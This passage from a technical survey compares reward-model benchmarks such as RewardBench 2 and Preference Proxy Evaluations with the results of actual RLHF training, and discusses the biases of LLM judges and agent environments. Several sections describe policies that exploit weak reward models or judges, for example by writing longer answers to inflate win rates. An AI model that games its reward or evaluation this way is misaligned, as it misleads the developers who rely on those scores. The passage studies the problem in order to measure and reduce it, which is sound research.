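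*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% on those. About 70% of the prompts were previously unpublished ones from real users. Leading models scored 20 points or more lower than on the first version. In Ties, one of the six domains, each question has several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one while keeping the gaps between the correct answers small.

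These tests take minutes and need no policy learner, but they don't measure what matters for RLHF, for two reasons. First, accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, not on the size of the gap. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 2 and 1, and another scores them 1.01 and 1.00. Both rank the answers correctly, but with a KL penalty the second hardly moves the policy. Second, the test answers differ from what the policy will produce as it learns, as do the held-out pairs in the robot tasks.

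*Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe, illustrates the second problem. Of the preference datasets compared, HelpSteer3 looked promising because it had the widest average gap between the reward model's scores for chosen and rejected answers. During training, however, the reward model could not consistently score the policy's own answers to HelpSteer3's complex instructions. The final run used prompts from another dataset.

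### Checking the tests against trained models

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) compared fixed tests with the results of actual training. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then ranked the answers with each of nine popular reward models. For each prompt, the top-ranked answer became the chosen one, and a lower-ranked answer picked at random became the rejected one. They then trained nine copies of Llama with DPO, one on each reward model's set of pairs, and put them on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. Users cast 12,190 votes.

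The table shows each trained model's Arena score next to its reward model's accuracy at telling correct from incorrect answers to problems a program can check.

| Reward model | Accuracy on checkable answers | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.60 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 0.64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.61 | 1189 |
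| none (Llama before training) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 0.56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.61 | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models produced policies that were no better than the original Llama. InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model was more accurate than its 7-billion-parameter one but produced a clearly worse policy. The two columns correlate at about 0.6, but this falls to about 0.05 if we leave out the most and least accurate reward models.

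Agreement with individual human votes was a better predictor. Frick and colleagues measured it on 16,038 earlier Arena votes and found a correlation of 0.77 with the final scores. Scoring each reward model on its weaker categories instead of its average raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak. The ability to rank 20 existing chatbots correctly had almost no correlation with the final scores. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with them, but Frick and colleagues had selected models that did well on that benchmark, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation unreliable.

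With only nine reward models, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The measure that gave 0.77 was also the best of many tried on the same nine results, so it would probably score lower on a new set of reward models. Frick and colleagues collected these results into a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. They caution that DPO learns from a fixed set of answers and may need different things from a reward model than PPO does.

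Malik and colleagues tested this with PPO, after first trying best-of-16 sampling with 113 reward models on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the best-of-16 results, so the benchmark is a good guide to how well a reward model chooses among finished answers.

They then ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similar ones, about as good as a version trained with DPO, which averaged 60.3. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. These were built from a different version of Llama than the policy, or were trained on different kinds of prompts. Even a reward model and a policy fine-tuned from the same base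 could be a poor match.

Best-of-$n$ chooses among answers that the original policy writes, while PPO changes the policy so that it writes new ones. A reward model can be accurate on the original answers and fail on the new ones, which may be why the benchmark predicts results for best-of-$n$ but not for PPO. The levelling-off in PPO also comes partly from the scoring, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from several settings, which hides any later decline. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model.

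The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still describes the relation between reward model accuracy and policy quality as poorly understood. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which write out their reasons before choosing an answer. They perform comparably on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. When each served as the reward for training Qwen3-8B, the training reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. The paper therefore assesses the written reasons as well as the choice. The difference may also be because Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy, which was an advantage in Malik and colleagues' experiments.

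Newer benchmarks for special purposes report how well they predict later performance, but from very few reward models:

| Benchmark | Outcome predicted | Its rank correlation | Rank correlation of the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized RewardBench | best-of-$n$ | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Personalized RewardBench | PPO | 0.37 | 0.03 and 0.14 |
| PRMB (counselling dialogues) | best-of-$n$ | 0.70 | 0.63 (RewardBench 2) |

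The values for *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) are consistent with six reward models, and with so few, even 0.37 could easily arise by chance. The values for *PRMB* (2026) are consistent with nine models, and swapping two neighbouring models in the ranking could account for the whole difference between 0.70 and 0.63. PRMB also scores the chosen answers by how closely their wording matches a reference counsellor's, which may have little to do with whether a client would find them helpful.

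For now, a fixed test is useful for rejecting poor reward models before training. To choose between two good ones, an experimenter still has to train a policy with each.

### Judges that share the learner's faults

AlpacaFarm and many later evaluations use a language model to judge the trained policy. Unlike random errors, a judge's biases do not average out with more prompts, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

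Length is the best-documented bias. In AlpacaFarm, answers from the starting model averaged 278 characters. Best-of-16 sampling raised the average to 570 and PPO raised it to 637 (the paper gives the last figure in tokens, but it capped answers at 300 tokens). Crowdworkers and simulated annotators both preferred longer answers and answers with lists. ChatGPT won 61% of its simulated comparisons when told to stay under 1,000 characters, and 89% without that limit in a later version of the evaluation with slightly different annotators. A method that only taught a model to write more could therefore raise its win rate a good deal.

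Longer answers may be better, so removing the effect of length completely could also mislead. The 2024 work on direct alignment methods added a length correction to training and found that it did not eliminate over-optimisation and might make it worse. Reporting average length and a length-adjusted win rate alongside the raw win rate at least lets readers see how much of a gain might come from length.

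Simulated annotators had two further biases. They favoured whichever answer came first, which the experimenter can cancel by randomising the order. They also favoured answers from the judging model itself. This bias is harder to correct, because a policy trained on a judge's preferences may pick up the judge's style.

AlpacaFarm's results show that training and scoring with the same judges can be misleading. According to the simulated annotators, PPO raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%. When people judged a PPO model trained on the simulated feedback, its win rate was 43%, slightly below the starting model's 44%. PPO trained on human comparisons reached 55%, so the simulated results correctly favoured PPO as a method but overstated how much the model trained on simulated feedback had improved.

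*Rufus-Air* trains the policy with an open reward model, a length penalty and no new human labels, and tracks a reward-model score on separate prompts. Such a score can detect overfitting to the training prompts, but it cannot detect errors in the reward model if it comes from that same model.

It seems best to use a judge from a different model family than the policy and its reward model. Malik and colleagues' results suggest that the reward model, by contrast, should be closely related to the policy. Models from different families may still share biases because their training data is similar, so people should judge at least the final models. In 2023, a human evaluation on AlpacaFarm's 805 instructions cost $242 per model, which is small compared with the cost of training most models now in use.

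### Environments for language-model agents

A language model that runs code, searches the web or uses other tools needs an environment, because what it sees next depends on what it has done. In 2025, several developers released shared collections of such tasks or interfaces for them, including Prime Intellect's Environments Hub, OpenEnv from Meta and Hugging Face, and NVIDIA's NeMo Gym. These releases let researchers train one agent on many tasks without writing new code to connect it to each, much as Gymnasium does for games and robots.

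These projects are mainly intended for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, for example by running unit tests on the agent's code. Some tasks use a language model as a judge where no exact check exists. Neither method uses human feedback, which an RLHF testbed must collect by selecting queries, showing them to people and storing the answers, as Uni-RLHF does. A standard interface between agent and environment does not do this by itself. These projects change quickly, so a researcher should check the current documentation for this feature before building it.

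A programmed check can still help compare RLHF methods if the experimenter hides it from the agent. The check then serves the same purpose as the ground-truth reward in B-Pref. It also allows a comparison run trained directly on that reward, which most language tasks lack.

But a check that only reports success or failure yields few preferences when the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, two independent attempts have different outcomes with probability $2p(1-p)$. At a success rate of 50%, half of all pairs give a preference. At 1%, only about 2% do, so 1,000 queries yield about 20 preferences. A person could still compare two failures and say which came closer. For their checkable problems, Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct. An RLHF experiment could do the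 same, or use checks that give partial credit.

The harder limitation is the evaluation paradox from the first section, since a developer who has a programmed check can usually train on it directly. People's judgement matters more for qualities that the check ignores, such as whether the code is readable or the agent asked before deleting a file. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, agreement with human votes predicted users' preferences better than accuracy on checkable answers did. A ranking of RLHF methods on programmed checks could therefore easily change when people judge the work. An experimenter could test this at moderate cost by asking people to compare pairs of runs that both passed the check in the same environments.
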